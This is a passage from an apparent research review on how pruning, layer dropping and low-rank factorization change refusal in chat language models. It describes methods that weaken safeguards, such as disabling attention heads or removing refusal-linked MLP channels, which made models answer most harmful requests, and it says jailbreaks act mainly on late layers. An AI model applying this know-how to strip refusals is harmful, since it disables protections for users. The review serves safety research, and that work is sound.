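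Copying MLP weights restored far more refusals than copying attention weights in both pairs. Some of the difference may only reflect how much Zong and colleagues copied, since the MLP parts of Llama-3.1-8B hold about four times as many weights as the attention parts. The role of the MLP is also still in dispute. In *Understanding and Enhancing Safety Mechanisms of LLMs via Safety-Specific Neuron*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) looked for the neurons most crucial for handling harmful queries and found them mostly in the attention parts.

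Zong and colleagues then divided the MLP parts into blocks of four layers and added them one at a time, always choosing the block that restored the most refusals. The block of layers 8 to 11 was chosen first in all six searches, one for each combination of pair and test set. In four searches it beat the next block by only one prompt, such as 10 refusals to 9. In the other two it tied on refusals and was chosen because it produced more safe answers of other kinds.

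The block at this depth still ranked first all six times, which suggests that the depth matters somewhat. It ranked first again in a check of the DeepSeek pair on 100 new prompts, where it restored 13 refusals and layers 20 to 23 restored 11. Copying the whole second half of that model restored 44, compared with 24 for the first half. Refusal in this pair looks spread through the network, with a slight peak in the middle. In the Llama pair, the block of layers 8 to 11 restored at most 2 of 30 refusals by itself, so the evidence for a peak there is very thin.

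Copying more safety-trained weights did not always increase refusals. On TwinPrompt, the DeepSeek model refused 24 prompts with six of the seven MLP blocks copied and 19 with all seven. On SGXSTest, copying a seventh block in the Llama pair cut refusals from 8 to 4. Five of the six searches had at least one such drop. Copying also caused false refusals. The DeepSeek model with all MLP blocks copied refused 33 of 100 harmless prompts.

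Zong and colleagues' result gives some support to the idea that removing a layer could increase refusal. *SLDR* (2026) does too, since it distinguishes layers that increase refusal when strengthened from layers that decrease it when strengthened.

### Enough for refusal, or needed for it

Copying weights into a model that does not refuse tests whether they are enough to produce refusal in combination with the rest of that model, while removing weights from a model that does refuse tests whether its refusal depends on them. Weights can be enough to produce refusal without being necessary for it, and vice versa.

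If two groups of layers can each trigger a refusal without the other, copying either group into the untrained model would restore refusals, but removing only one would not affect them because the other would still work. Removing an early layer that processes input text in a general way could stop refusals, but copying it would have little effect because the untrained model already has a layer that does this equally well.

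The early layers that Zhao and colleagues found may well be this kind of reading layer. When Zong and colleagues copied the MLP parts of layers 4 to 7 in the Llama pair, they restored one refusal on one test set and none on the others. The comparison is only suggestive, because the two studies used different models and this test left out the attention parts.

Several other studies ask where a change is enough to alter behavior, and they mostly point to the middle too:

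- *Alignment is Localized* (2025) copied activations from a preference-trained model into its base model, one layer at a time. The effect was concentrated in a narrow range of middle layers, though the study covers one pair of models and general preferences, not refusal.
- *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (2025) confined safety training to 16 of the 48 layers of a 14B Qwen2.5 model. Training layers 17 to 32 gave a better balance of safety and reasoning than training an earlier or later set.
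- *Adding Alignment Control to Language Models* (2025) trained only the first or only the last few layers of Llama-3.1-8B on human preferences. Training the first layer alone gave a win rate of 13.9% on a test of helpfulness, against 4.9% for the last layer.

Compression removes parts of a model that already refuses, so its effect on refusal depends on which parts refusal needs. None of the copying and training experiments tests this directly, but they suggest that safety training has more effect in the early and middle layers, which would make late layers safer to drop.

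### Counting the overlap

The table below puts the results for 32-layer models side by side.

| Result | Model | Layers |
|---|---|---|
| Block Influence discards | Llama-2-7B | 21–29 |
| Block Influence discards | Baichuan2-7B | 22–30 |
| Cutting the deepest eight except the final layer discards | Any | 23–30 |
| Cutting the final eight discards | Any | 24–31 |
| Removal most often stops refusal | Llama-2-7B | 4–6 |
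| Removal most often stops refusal | Mistral-7B | 2–6 |
| Harmful and harmless prompts diverge | Llama-2-7B-chat | 6–14 |
| Harmful and harmless prompts diverge | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 6–12 |
| Harmful and harmless prompts diverge | Phi-3-mini | 11–15 |
| MLP block chosen first in copying | Llama-3.1-8B | 8–11 |

The pruning rules discard layers between 21 and 31, and the refusal studies point to layers between 2 and 15, so the two sets do not overlap. Layers 16 to 20 are in neither set.

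Pruning can be quite heavy before it reaches the safety layers. If Llama-2-7B were pruned one layer at a time, backward from layer 30, the seventeenth cut would be the first to remove a published safety layer, layer 14. By then, more than half of the model's 32 layers would be gone. Gromov and colleagues found that Llama-2 models fell to guessing on MMLU once they had lost 45% to 55% of their layers, which is 14 to 18 layers for a model of this size. Llama-2-7B would therefore fall to guessing on MMLU at about the point where pruning reached its safety layers.

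This counts against the simplest version of the refusal-first view, in which scores computed on ordinary text mark the refusal layers as redundant. But Men and colleagues scored base models, while the refusal studies used mostly chat models, whose scores could differ. The finding of zero overlap also depends on using Llama-like models. In Qwen models, Gromov and colleagues found similar blocks near the start, and in the Qwen-based DeepSeek pair, layers 20 to 23 restored nearly as many refusals as layers 8 to 11. Cutting the deepest quarter of that model, except its final layer, would remove layers 20 to 26, so the overlap would not be zero.

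The table also fits poorly with the results of dropping layers. Llama-3-8B-Instruct complied with most plain harmful requests after Li and Harris shortened it by Block Influence. If refusal depended only on layers 2 to 15, the model should still have refused without layers 21 to 29. Its compliance needs an explanation, even though the model was badly damaged.

### Recognizing harm and producing a refusal

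One possible explanation is that the early and middle layers detect that a request is harmful, and later layers turn that into the words of a refusal. Studies that look for the point where harmful and harmless prompts diverge would then find only the detection, and dropping late layers could stop refusals while leaving detection intact.

Lee and colleagues provide the best evidence on this. They first removed refusal from six chat models by further training. They then ran each damaged model alongside the original and replaced the damaged model's activations at one layer with the original's, for the prompt and every token of the response. This did not restore refusals at early layers, but from a certain depth on it did, and the change was abrupt. That depth was around the middle of Llama-3.1-8B and between about half and four fifths of the way through the other five models.

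Once the activations at that depth were right, the later layers could produce a refusal, even though the harmful training had changed those layers too. This suggests that the layers up to that depth largely determine whether the model refuses, and that the later ones have the more general role of turning the result into text.

Later layers can still prevent a refusal. Lee and colleagues repeated the training with the first 18 layers of Llama-3.1-8B frozen, so that only the upper layers could change. Refusal again fell to almost zero. The original activations now restored it from layers 27 and 28, later than before, and these are among the layers that Block Influence discards in Llama-2-7B. Freezing the published safety layers did not clearly protect refusal better than freezing the same number of layers elsewhere.

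The experiment shows that changing only late layers can stop refusal, but not that refusal depends on the late layers a compressor would remove. Training can make a layer promote answering, whereas deleting the layer only removes what it contributed.

Zhao and colleagues' comparison of activations also suggests a role for late layers. Plain harmful requests and jailbreak versions of them produced similar activations through the middle layers and differed only in the late ones. They conclude that jailbreaks work mainly by interfering with the later layers. This fits the mismatch between detection and refusal that Li and Harris found under layer skipping, though in Li and Harris's restoration test, two layers just past the middle mattered more than the final one.

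Zong and colleagues' Llama pair seems to point the other way, since copying the first half of the layers restored up to 18 of 30 refusals and copying the second half restored at most 2. This suggests that safety training did not need to change the later layers much, presumably because a model without safety training can already write a refusal and lacks only the signal to do so. But the model that received the first half still had a complete second half of its own, so the result cannot show that a model can refuse without the later layers.

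If late layers mostly do general work, dropping them should damage refusals about as much as other short written answers, as the general-damage view predicts.

Lu and colleagues removed late layers from chat models without measuring refusal, and Zhao and colleagues removed early ones without measuring capability. A fairly simple experiment could remove equally long runs of layers at each depth from one chat model, without retraining, and score every version on refusals, harmless short answers and a classifier for harmful prompts. If removing late layers reduced refusals well before it harmed short answers, while the classifier still worked, the late layers would have a specific role in producing refusals that the published sets of safety layers do not cover.

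## What happens when attention heads and channels are removed

Dropping a layer deletes all its heads and channels at once. Pruning individual heads and channels is more precise, so it could remove the parts that produce refusal and leave more of the model intact. The published experiments on heads seem to contradict each other.

Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *On the Role of Attention Heads in Large Language Model Safety*, disabled one of the 1,024 heads in Llama-2-7B-chat by changing 0.006% of the model's parameters. The average attack success rate on three sets of harmful requests rose from 0.04 to 0.64. In Vicuna-7B, it rose from 0.27 to 0.55. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads*, also concluded that refusal is concentrated in a small share of heads, because four chat models gave many more harmful answers when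 a moderate number of heads were disabled. But Srivastava and Panda (2026), in *Attention Is Where You Attack*, set the output of up to 20 supposed safety heads to zero in three chat models, and each model lost at most one of its 39 to 50 refusals.

### Flattening a head and deleting it

Much of the conflict comes from what "disabling" a head means. For each token, a head computes a weighted average,

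a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₙvₙ,

where each v is a vector computed from one of the tokens so far and the weights a add up to 1. The weights determine which tokens the head attends to.

Zhou and colleagues disabled attention heads in two ways. They either made all of a head's attention weights equal, so it could no longer pick out the tokens that mattered, or left those weights alone and shrank the head's output almost to zero. Pruning a head has the second effect, because a deleted head adds nothing to the residual stream.

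The rise to 0.64 came from equal weights. The table gives ASR for Llama-2-7B-chat in a related test, with both methods.

| Test set | Equal weights | Output shrunk to almost zero |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 0.59 | 0.07 |
| JailbreakBench | 0.65 | 0.06 |
| Malicious Instruct | 0.67 | 0.05 |

The change that resembles pruning therefore hardly affected refusal. It also had little effect when Zhou and colleagues disabled the same one to five heads for every request. Shrinking the heads' output raised ASR by at most 0.03, while making their attention weights equal raised it by 0.58 to 0.72. Shrinking had a somewhat larger effect on Vicuna, raising ASR by 0.04 to 0.16.

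Zhou and colleagues conclude that these heads extract information needed for refusal, and that a model may have enough redundancy to compensate for the loss of a head's output. Another possible explanation is that a head with equal weights writes an average of everything in the prompt to the residual stream, so later layers receive a misleading signal instead of none. If so, the experiment shows that a malfunctioning head can stop refusal, but not that the model needs the head to refuse.

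*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that a model gives no special meaning to an output of zero. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) splits a head's output into its average over some reference text and the part that varies with the input. Zeroing the head removes both, while replacing its output with the average removes only the varying part. A model could therefore refuse less after a head is zeroed because later layers relied on the average, even if the head did nothing specific to harmful requests. This matters for explaining refusal but less for predicting the effects of pruning, since a pruned head does contribute zero.

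### How the heads were chosen

In their main experiment, Zhou and colleagues chose a different head for each harmful request, but a compressor has to remove the same heads for every request. For a single head, choosing per request rather than using a fixed head made little difference when they set the attention weights equal, but a large difference when they shrank the head's output. Altering three heads chosen separately for each request raised the attack success rate (ASR) by 0.32 on one test set and 0.41 on another, while altering three fixed heads changed it by 0.02 and −0.01.

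This may explain why the other two studies disagree even though both removed the heads' output. Huang and colleagues chose heads for each request and removed up to 200. Srivastava and Panda used a fixed set for each model, made up of heads that attend strongly to the system prompt (the developer's instructions that precede the user's message). A head can attend to the system prompt without being necessary for refusal, especially in a model that has learned to refuse without one.

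The studies also disagree about where the important heads are. Zhou and colleagues found the most influential head in an early layer of Llama-2-7B-chat, while Huang and colleagues found the important heads mainly in the middle and upper layers of the same model. *When Thinking Backfires* (2025) found heads that support refusal mostly in the lower layers of a reasoning model. Removing them lowered refusal more than removing random heads, but the experiment measured refusal with a classifier on the model's activations, not from its answers.

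### Other models, prompt formats and scoring

The largest effect from removing a single head was in Llama-2-7B-chat, and it may not carry over to other models. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) zeroed each of the 336 heads in Qwen2.5-1.5B, one at a time, and found no change in refusal. Removing all the attention output from a middle layer also left refusal at 100%, but removing it from the first layer made the model's text incoherent. In Phi-3-medium, a 14B model with 40 layers, the first layer was again the only one where removing attention cut refusal substantially, from 100% to 69%. However, only 69% of the responses were coherent after that removal, and the test used only 16 prompts.

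Zhou and colleagues' prompt format probably increased the effect. They put each request in a plain question-and-answer format instead of the chat format Llama-2 was trained on. With the official format and a short system prompt, ASR rose from 0 to a little over 0.3 after they made one head's attention weights equal. That rise is still large, but it is about half the size of the headline result.

Zhou and colleagues scored responses with a long list of refusal words, which included "However" and "illegal", and counted repetitive and very short responses as harmless. These rules should keep most broken text from counting as a successful attack. They also explain why the attack success rate (ASR) fell when the team disabled more than about three heads, since the model began to produce nonsense.

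Huang and colleagues used Llama Guard 3 on 50 harmful prompts. They noticed that one model, Qwen-7B-Chat, began none of its responses with "I'm sorry, but I'm not sure what you mean by" when 50 heads were removed, but 46% of them when 200 were removed. A phrase matcher would count these confused responses as refusals. The opposite error happened in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, where removing more attention seemed to reduce refusal to zero, but a reading of the responses showed that they were gibberish.

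Neither study that found a drop in refusal shows that refusal fell further than other writing abilities. Zhou and colleagues found little loss on five yes-or-no and multiple-choice tests, usually a smaller one than after pruning with SparseGPT or Wanda, but such tests can miss serious damage to a model's writing. Huang and colleagues report capability only for models with all their heads working.

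### What this suggests about pruning heads

Deleting a few fixed heads seems unlikely to remove refusal, but compression usually removes far more. Pruning 20% of the heads in Llama-2-7B-chat would delete about 205, close to the number at which the models tested by Huang and colleagues gave very short or incoherent responses. The researchers chose heads for their link to refusal, so pruning the same number by an ordinary redundancy score might do less damage. None of these studies removed that many heads by an ordinary score and measured refusal.

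Head removal can also increase refusal. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) identified heads in reasoning models that suppress refusal. Zeroing 3% of the heads brought harmful outputs below 10%, but removing too many made generation collapse. The paper also notes that language models can self-repair, meaning that the remaining parts compensate for a missing one. A head could therefore look unimportant when researchers remove it alone, and more important when they also remove its substitutes.

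Huang and colleagues tried to make refusal less dependent on particular heads. They fine-tuned each model on its own responses to 256 harmful instructions while randomly switching off half the heads, so the model had to learn to refuse with many combinations of heads. They also trained it on ordinary instructions with all heads active, to preserve its usefulness.

After training, harmful answers increased much more slowly as attention heads were removed. Four automated jailbreak attacks had succeeded between 38% and 100% of the time before training. After it, they succeeded at most 2% of the time on three of the models and up to 21% on Qwen2-7B. False refusals barely changed. Llama-3-8B refused 60.2% of a difficult set of harmless prompts, down from 62.6%. Most capability scores changed by less than two points.

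This is promising for pruning, but the reported comparison is with the original models, so some of the gain may come from the extra safety training rather than from switching off heads. It is also unclear whether the trained models would keep refusing after ordinary pruning, which permanently removes many heads at once.

### Why channels may matter more than heads

In *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, Weng, He and colleagues (2026) offer a reason why removing attention heads and removing MLP channels could have different effects. They studied 18 pairs of base and chat models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, with 1B to 27B parameters. In all 36 models, a linear classifier separated harmful prompts from harmless ones better using attention outputs than using MLP outputs, with the largest difference in early layers.

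To measure support for refusal, they converted the residual stream at each point into scores z for the tokens in the vocabulary. They then computed

R = log Σ exp(zᵣ) − log Σ exp(z_c),

where r runs over tokens typical of refusals and c over tokens typical of compliance. The change in R across an attention or MLP part is that part's contribution to refusal. They subtracted the average contribution on harmless prompts from the average on harmful ones, so a part that encourages refusal of everything scores zero.

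By this measure, the MLP parts contributed more than the attention parts in all 18 chat models. They also contributed more in every chat model than in its base version, although the chat models were not systematically better at separating harmful from harmless prompts. Weng and colleagues also changed the output of early attention parts, which shifted the refusal score. Restoring the original output of later MLP parts undid substantially more of this shift than restoring that of later attention parts.

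If many heads carry the information that a request is harmful, deleting a few of them should have little effect on refusals. Deleting MLP channels could damage the step that turns this information into a refusal. Consistent with this account, Llama-2-7B-chat stayed nearly as safe when Zhou and colleagues gave it the attention weights of its base model, and Zong and colleagues restored more refusals by copying MLP weights than by copying attention weights.

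The final quarter of the layers supplied 64% of the MLP's positive contributions to refusal in the median chat model, compared with 23% in the median base model. In a 32-layer model, that quarter is layers 24 to 31, which overlap heavily with the layers that Block Influence drops from Llama-2-7B. Late layers may therefore play a role in refusal that the published sets of safety layers miss.

That conclusion is tentative. The measure treats every intermediate state as if it were the model's final state, which probably works better in later layers. Weng and colleagues also measured the base and chat models on differently formatted prompts. When they gave both models in six pairs identical input, the MLP's contribution still rose in all six, but its distribution across layers varied. They did not test whether deleting channels makes refusal fail.

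### Removing channels linked to refusal

Targeted experiments suggest that refusal can depend heavily on a fixed set of MLP channels. In *Mask2Shield*, Ying, Xu and colleagues (2026) used an existing method to remove channels that respond differently to harmful and harmless prompts. Out of 313 harmful requests, the number that produced harmful responses rose from 1 to 261 for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 5 to 270 for Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. The study's capability scores appear to describe the models before any channels were removed, so they do not show how much the removal damaged other abilities.

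*Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* (2024) reports that copying the activations of about 3% to 6% of MLP neurons from safety-trained models into versions without that training recovered over 90% of the safety performance. This shows that these neurons can be enough to produce safe behavior, but not that refusal would fail if they were removed.

Like the experiment by Wei and colleagues, these searches were targeted, so we can learn little from them about ordinary compression. Ying and colleagues' main experiment suggests that the vulnerability depends on training. They trained models to refuse while such channels were switched off, then repeated the search and removal on the finished models. Across ten models, removal led to between 80 and 279 harmful responses out of 313 before this training, and between 1 and 44 after it.

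Ying and colleagues also removed increasing shares of the channels from one of the trained models, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. ASR stayed below 6% throughout, and with 10% of channels removed, a judge model rated every response as invalid. The model stopped writing coherently before harmful compliance appeared, as the general-damage view would predict once refusal no longer depends on a small set of channels.

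### Pruning channels at run time

Patel and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on channel pruning that is not designed to remove refusal. They tested Llama-2-7B-chat, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and Gemma-3-12B-IT on adversarial prompts from WildJailbreak. They pruned channels that feed the attention output matrix and the second MLP matrix in every layer except the first six and last three. Leaving some of the late MLPs intact may have protected refusal.

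Their starting point was Probe Pruning, an existing method that chooses channels anew for each batch of prompts. It runs a small sample of the current activations a few layers ahead and combines the result with stored activations from C4. The score of channel k is

Iₖ = ‖Xₖ‖² · √(Σᵢ Wᵢₖ⁴),

where Xₖ holds the channel's activations and Wᵢₖ is the weight connecting it to output i. A channel scores low if it is barely active or if the weights that read it are small. The method removes the lowest-scoring channels.

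Patel and colleagues add a gate that is supposed to detect harmful prompts. It compares the pattern of activity across channels, p, with stored patterns for harmful and harmless prompts. The distance from a stored pattern q is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

D(p, q) = Σ p log(p / q),

which is zero when the patterns match. When the current pattern is closer to the harmful one, the method reserves places for the channels most active on harmful prompts, up to 30% of all channels. It fills the remaining places by the ordinary score.

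The condition printed in the paper is D(p, harmful) − D(p, harmless) ≥ τ, where τ is a fixed margin. Since D grows with distance, this would apply the protection to prompts that look less harmful, which is the opposite of the stated purpose. This is probably a sign error in the text, not in the code.

The refusal rates given earlier were for Llama-2-7B-chat with 30% of its channels removed: 32% with random pruning, 38% with Probe Pruning and 57% with the gate. In relative terms, the gate's refusal rate for Gemma was only 13% higher than Probe Pruning's, but 48% higher than random pruning's. The comparison omits the unpruned models' refusal rates, so it shows which method kept more refusals but not how many each one lost.

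A second test also included harmless prompts.

| Model | Channels removed | "Accuracy", Probe Pruning | "Accuracy", with gate | False acceptance, Probe Pruning | False acceptance, with gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 15% | 0.702 | 0.808 | 0.290 | 0.201 |
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 30% | 0.624 | 0.741 | 0.313 | 0.254 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 15% | 0.891 | 0.916 | 0.058 | 0.050 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 30% | 0.820 | 0.858 | 0.169 | 0.092 |

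"Accuracy" here means refusing harmful prompts and answering harmless ones, and false acceptance means failing to refuse harmful ones. Patel and colleagues assign the unpruned models a perfect score by definition. Some figures are inconsistent. For Llama with 30% removed, the paper's text gives Probe Pruning an accuracy of 0.575, not 0.624. It gives false acceptance rates of 0.353 without the gate and 0.216 with it, instead of 0.313 and 0.254. The gate does better in both versions, but the size of its advantage is uncertain.

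The gate may also help by preserving general writing ability, since the channels most active on harmful prompts probably include many that are active on all prompts. Without a capability benchmark, the study cannot separate this effect from any specific effect on refusal, or show that pruning weakens refusal more than other abilities. Toxicity falls again at heavy pruning, but Patel and colleagues suggest that this may be because the text becomes flatter and less coherent.

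### Standard structured pruning methods

There seem to be no published refusal results for models pruned with LLM-Pruner (Ma et al.) or SliceGPT, a 2024 method that narrows the residual stream. This is surprising because both are well-known ways to compress a model permanently.

Broader studies of compression and safety have mostly tested methods other than structured pruning. *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability* covers quantization and two ways of removing individual weights, Wanda and magnitude pruning. *Beyond Perplexity*, by Xu and colleagues, did not test structured pruning. *LLMCBench* (2024), a benchmark for compressed models, measures robustness and truthfulness in its trustworthiness section, but not refusal.

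Patel and colleagues' results are a weak substitute for tests of LLM-Pruner. Their method can keep different channels for a harmful prompt than for an ordinary one, while LLM-Pruner permanently removes the same channels for every prompt.

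## What low-rank factorization does to refusal

Low-rank factorization keeps every layer, head and channel, but removes the weakest patterns from each weight matrix. Whether this harms refusal depends on how much of the refusal signal those patterns carry. It is clear from the SVD what to measure, but no one seems to have published measurements for a chat model compressed this way.

### When truncation removes the refusal signal

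In the SVD of a weight matrix W, each rank-one pattern k has an input direction vₖ, an output direction uₖ and a singular value σₖ. Suppose W writes to the residual stream and r is the refusal direction, scaled to length 1. For an input x, the matrix pushes the residual stream along r by

r · Wx = Σ σₖ (r · uₖ)(vₖ · x).

If truncation keeps the first K patterns, the lost signal is the same sum over the patterns with k > K. Plain SVD discards patterns based on σₖ alone, but a pattern with a small σₖ can still matter for refusal if its output points along r and harmful requests strongly activate its input.

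Take a matrix with three patterns, and an input that activates each of them equally.

| Pattern | Singular value | r · u | v · x | Refusal signal | Share of squared energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.1 | 1 | 1.00 | 79.4% |
| 2 | 5 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.50 | 19.8% |
| 3 | 1 | 0.99 | 1 | 0.99 | 0.8% |

Squared energy, the sum of the squared singular values, is a common measure of how much of a matrix remains after truncation. Keeping two patterns retains 99.2% of the squared energy but cuts the refusal signal by 40%, from 2.49 to 1.50.

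Truncation can also leave the refusal signal intact. If r lies along the first output direction, the signal is 10, and all of it survives even when only the first pattern is kept and a fifth of the energy is lost. Truncation can even strengthen refusal. If the third pattern reduced the refusal signal, with r · u equal to −0.99, the full signal would be 0.51, and dropping that pattern would raise it to 1.50. These numbers are invented to show what is possible, and the outcome in a real model has to be measured.

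Calibration data can change which case applies. *SVD-LLM* and similar methods rank patterns by their effect on the outputs for sample text. Suppose harmful requests activate the third pattern six times as strongly as ordinary text does, giving a full refusal signal of 1.00 + 0.50 + 5.94 = 7.44. Calibration on ordinary text would discard the third pattern and leave 1.50, or 20% of the signal. If the calibration text activated the third pattern as strongly as harmful requests do, and the three activations were uncorrelated, the pattern's effective strength would be 6. The method would then discard the second pattern and keep 93% of the signal.

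The refusal signal lost in one matrix can't be larger than the total error in that matrix's output on the same prompt. A method that accurately reproduces the outputs for harmful requests therefore keeps the signal, but accuracy on Wikipedia text doesn't guarantee this.

Asante and colleagues make a related argument in an appendix to *Decomposed Trust*. They write the refusal vector as a combination of a matrix's output directions and point out that a truncated matrix can no longer produce the part that lies along the discarded ones. The squared size of this missing part is

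Σ (r · uₖ)², summed over the discarded patterns,

and it can only grow or stay the same as compression becomes heavier. They conclude that factorization can limit a model's ability to refuse.

This measure ignores how strongly an input activates each pattern. In the example above, it would count 98% of the refusal direction as missing, although the signal falls by only 40%. It also covers only one matrix at a time. In a 40-layer model such as LLaMA-2 13B, 80 matrices write to the residual stream, and if one can no longer produce a direction, another may still do so. The argument applies equally to directions that support arithmetic or grammar, so it gives no reason to expect refusal to fail first.

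### Small edits with large effects

In real models, a low-energy part of a matrix can have a large effect on refusal, as Wei and colleagues showed by removing ranks selected for their role in refusal. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) used a low-rank edit in *ProSafePrune* to reduce false refusal. They compared a model's activations on harmful requests, ordinary requests and harmless requests that sound dangerous. They then weakened output directions that the last group shared with harmful requests but not with ordinary ones. They used WildGuard to judge the responses. For comparison, they tried a less selective edit that ignored the dangerous-sounding harmless requests.

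| Llama-2-7B | Original | Selective edit | Less selective edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless prompts answered, OR-Bench | 11.0% | 73.0% | 90.5% |
| Harmless prompts answered, PHTest | 61.5% | 94.5% | 96.5% |
| Harmful prompts refused, AdvBench | 100% | 98.5% | 79.5% |
| Harmful prompts refused, JailbreakBench | 96.0% | 94.0% | 71.0% |

The selective edit removed most false refusals and few genuine ones. General ability scores rose slightly, from 37.1 to 39.6 on MMLU and from 23.0 to 25.5 on GSM8K. The gain on OR-Bench may be somewhat inflated, because Chen and colleagues also used OR-Bench prompts to find the directions, but false refusals fell on PHTest too. Results were similar on Llama-3-8B, which answered 71% of OR-Bench prompts after the edit, up from 33%, and refused 96.5% of AdvBench prompts, down from 99%.

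Chen and colleagues prove that their edit removes at most a small share of a matrix's energy, and they infer that it should hardly affect general ability. But the edit changed the model's answers to most OR-Bench prompts, so the share of energy removed is a poor guide to how much a model's refusals will change.

The effect was also spread over several kinds of matrix. Editing only one kind raised the share of OR-Bench prompts answered to at most 30.5%, while editing all of them raised it to 73%. A calculation for one matrix, like the one above, may therefore be of little use for predicting how the whole model behaves.

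An ordinary compressor doesn't target these directions, and some of them may have large singular values that truncation would keep. Low-rank components can also preserve safety. *LSSF* (2026) builds them for that purpose and reports that they maintained a model's safety alignment through several kinds of fine-tuning.

*The Truth is in There* (2023) found that drastically reducing the rank of matrices in selected layers made three language models better at answering questions, perhaps because the discarded patterns held conflicting answers. Newer methods compress most of the matrices in a model and usually lower its accuracy. Still, the older result shows that a model can remain accurate after a matrix loses much of what it used to do.

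### What Decomposed Trust measured

*Decomposed Trust* is the broadest study of how low-rank factorization affects a model's trustworthiness. Asante and colleagues compressed LLaMA-2 13B Base with plain SVD, with FWSVD, which first weights the parameters by estimated importance, and with BASEL, which selects patterns by their meaning for a task. They compressed Qwen-2.5 7B with plain SVD only. The number after each method's name below is the percentage of the summed singular values that it kept. (In the three-pattern example, keeping two patterns would count as 94% on this scale, compared with 99.2% of squared energy.)

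In one test, the model received a conversation containing personal data, such as names and phone numbers, followed by a request for that data. The zero-shot version of the prompt had no examples, while the protected version included examples of refusing to disclose such data.

| Version of LLaMA-2 13B Base | Zero-shot: refused | Zero-shot: leaked | Protected: refused | Protected: leaked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
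| Uncompressed | 2.42% | 5.67% | 49.33% | 3.33% |
| SVD-70 | 0.00% | 47.25% | 48.96% | 23.63% |
| SVD-50 | 0.08% | 56.58% | 40.79% | 29.21% |
| FWSVD-70 | 0.00% | 26.25% | 48.29% | 13.25% |
| FWSVD-50 | 0.08% | 49.17% | 27.42% | 25.13% |
| BASEL-70 | 0.00% | 42.00% | 8.88% | 21.42% |
| BASEL-50 | 0.25% | 42.42% | 2.25% | 27.33% |

Leakage rose sharply in every compressed version. Lost refusals can explain very little of the zero-shot increase, although Asante and colleagues attribute the rise in leakage to damaged safety mechanisms. The uncompressed model refused only 2.42% of the zero-shot requests, while leakage rose by 21 to 51 points after compression. In about 92% of cases, the uncompressed model had neither refused nor leaked anything. The uncompressed 7B model leaked nothing in this test while refusing only 0.42% of requests, so a model can have low leakage without refusing.

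The protected prompts are more informative, because the original model refused about half of them. With SVD-70 and FWSVD-70, refusals hardly changed, yet leakage rose to four to seven times its original level. The compressed models disclosed data in cases where the original had not refused. With BASEL, refusals fell from 49% to 9% at the milder setting. But the prompt included examples showing the model how to refuse, so this drop may mean that the model has become worse at copying a pattern, and it is weak evidence about refusals learned in safety training.

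A third version of the test showed the model examples of leaking. Asante and colleagues write that the compressed models leaked slightly less than the original because compression had also weakened their ability to follow instructions. Their figures mostly support this, but FWSVD-70 leaked slightly more than the original (34.3% against 33.5%). SVD-70 refused more often than the original (43.5% against 32.9%). The entries for SVD-50 and FWSVD-50 are identical to two decimal places, which suggests a copying error.

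### Ethics, robustness and memorized data

In the ethics test, models had to label short descriptions of actions as wrong or not wrong. Without examples, accuracy fell from 52.9% to 12.8% under SVD-50 and to 5.0% under SVD-30. Asante and colleagues take this as a sign of weaker alignment.

Guessing between two labels should give about 50% accuracy, so the original model was barely better than guessing, and 12.8% is far worse. Most likely, the compressed models often gave no usable label and the scoring counted this as an error, although the paper describes accuracy as covering only definite answers. The results with examples in the prompt support this explanation, because most of the apparent loss of ethical judgment disappeared once the examples showed the models what kind of answer to give. SVD-50 reached 56.7%, while SVD-70 and FWSVD-70 scored 64.8% and 77.2%, both above the original's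 63.1%. The paper's text, however, says that all the compressed models scored below the original in this setting.

Asante and colleagues measured robustness by how much accuracy fell when someone reworded classification questions to cause mistakes. This rewording is unrelated to jailbreaks. Of nine compressed versions of LLaMA-2, all nine lost less accuracy than the original model on a test of duplicate questions, seven did on sentiment and three did on logical inference. Plain SVD reduced the loss for Qwen-2.5 7B on all three tests. On sentiment, for example, the loss shrank from 21.9 points to 2.3 under SVD-70 and to almost nothing under SVD-50.

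They explain the improvement by the ratio of a matrix's largest singular value to its smallest, since a high ratio makes outputs more sensitive to small changes. Dropping small singular values lowers the ratio, from 10 to 2 in the three-pattern example. Alternatively, the compressed models may have done badly on the unaltered questions too, leaving little room for their accuracy to fall. The results tables give only the fall in accuracy, so they can't rule this out. In three cases the models did slightly better on the altered questions, which would happen occasionally if they were guessing. A separate analysis found that the token embeddings and the second MLP matrix were among the parts most sensitive to altered wording, but it did not examine refusal.

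Compression also made models less likely to repeat email addresses from their training data. For LLaMA-2 13B Base, the leakage rate fell from 3.99% to between 0.002% and 0.79%. The 3.99% seems to be for a version fine-tuned on mathematics, because another table gives the same figure for that version and 1.91% for the base model. All the compressed versions leaked less than either of these.

This test contains the study's only refusal figures for a compressed Qwen model. Qwen-2.5 7B refused 5.3% of the requests before compression, 0.14% under SVD-70 and 0.09% under SVD-50. Its leakage, only 0.44% before compression, also nearly disappeared. The result fits both the refusal-first view and the general-damage view, and telling them apart would require a measure of how well the compressed model still wrote.

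Fairness also mostly declined in a test in which models predicted people's incomes from census records, but this has no direct connection to refusal.

The study's main limitation for refusal is that LLaMA-2 13B Base had no safety training, and none of the tests used a standard set of harmful requests. Asante and colleagues tested chat models only uncompressed. In the email test with the longest context, LLaMA-2 Chat refused 77% of requests at 7B and 58% at 13B, while the base models refused less than 1%. Running the same test on a compressed chat model could therefore have shown whether compression reduces refusals. They also ran their jailbreak version of the ethics test only on uncompressed models.

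### Refusal directions in pruned and quantized models

The closest evidence from model internals comes from *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability*, in which Chhabra and Khalili studied pruning and quantization rather than low-rank factorization. They compressed Llama-2-7B-chat and Llama-3-8B-Instruct by half and recomputed the refusal direction in each compressed model. By suppressing and adding this direction, they confirmed that a single direction still controlled refusal in all of them.

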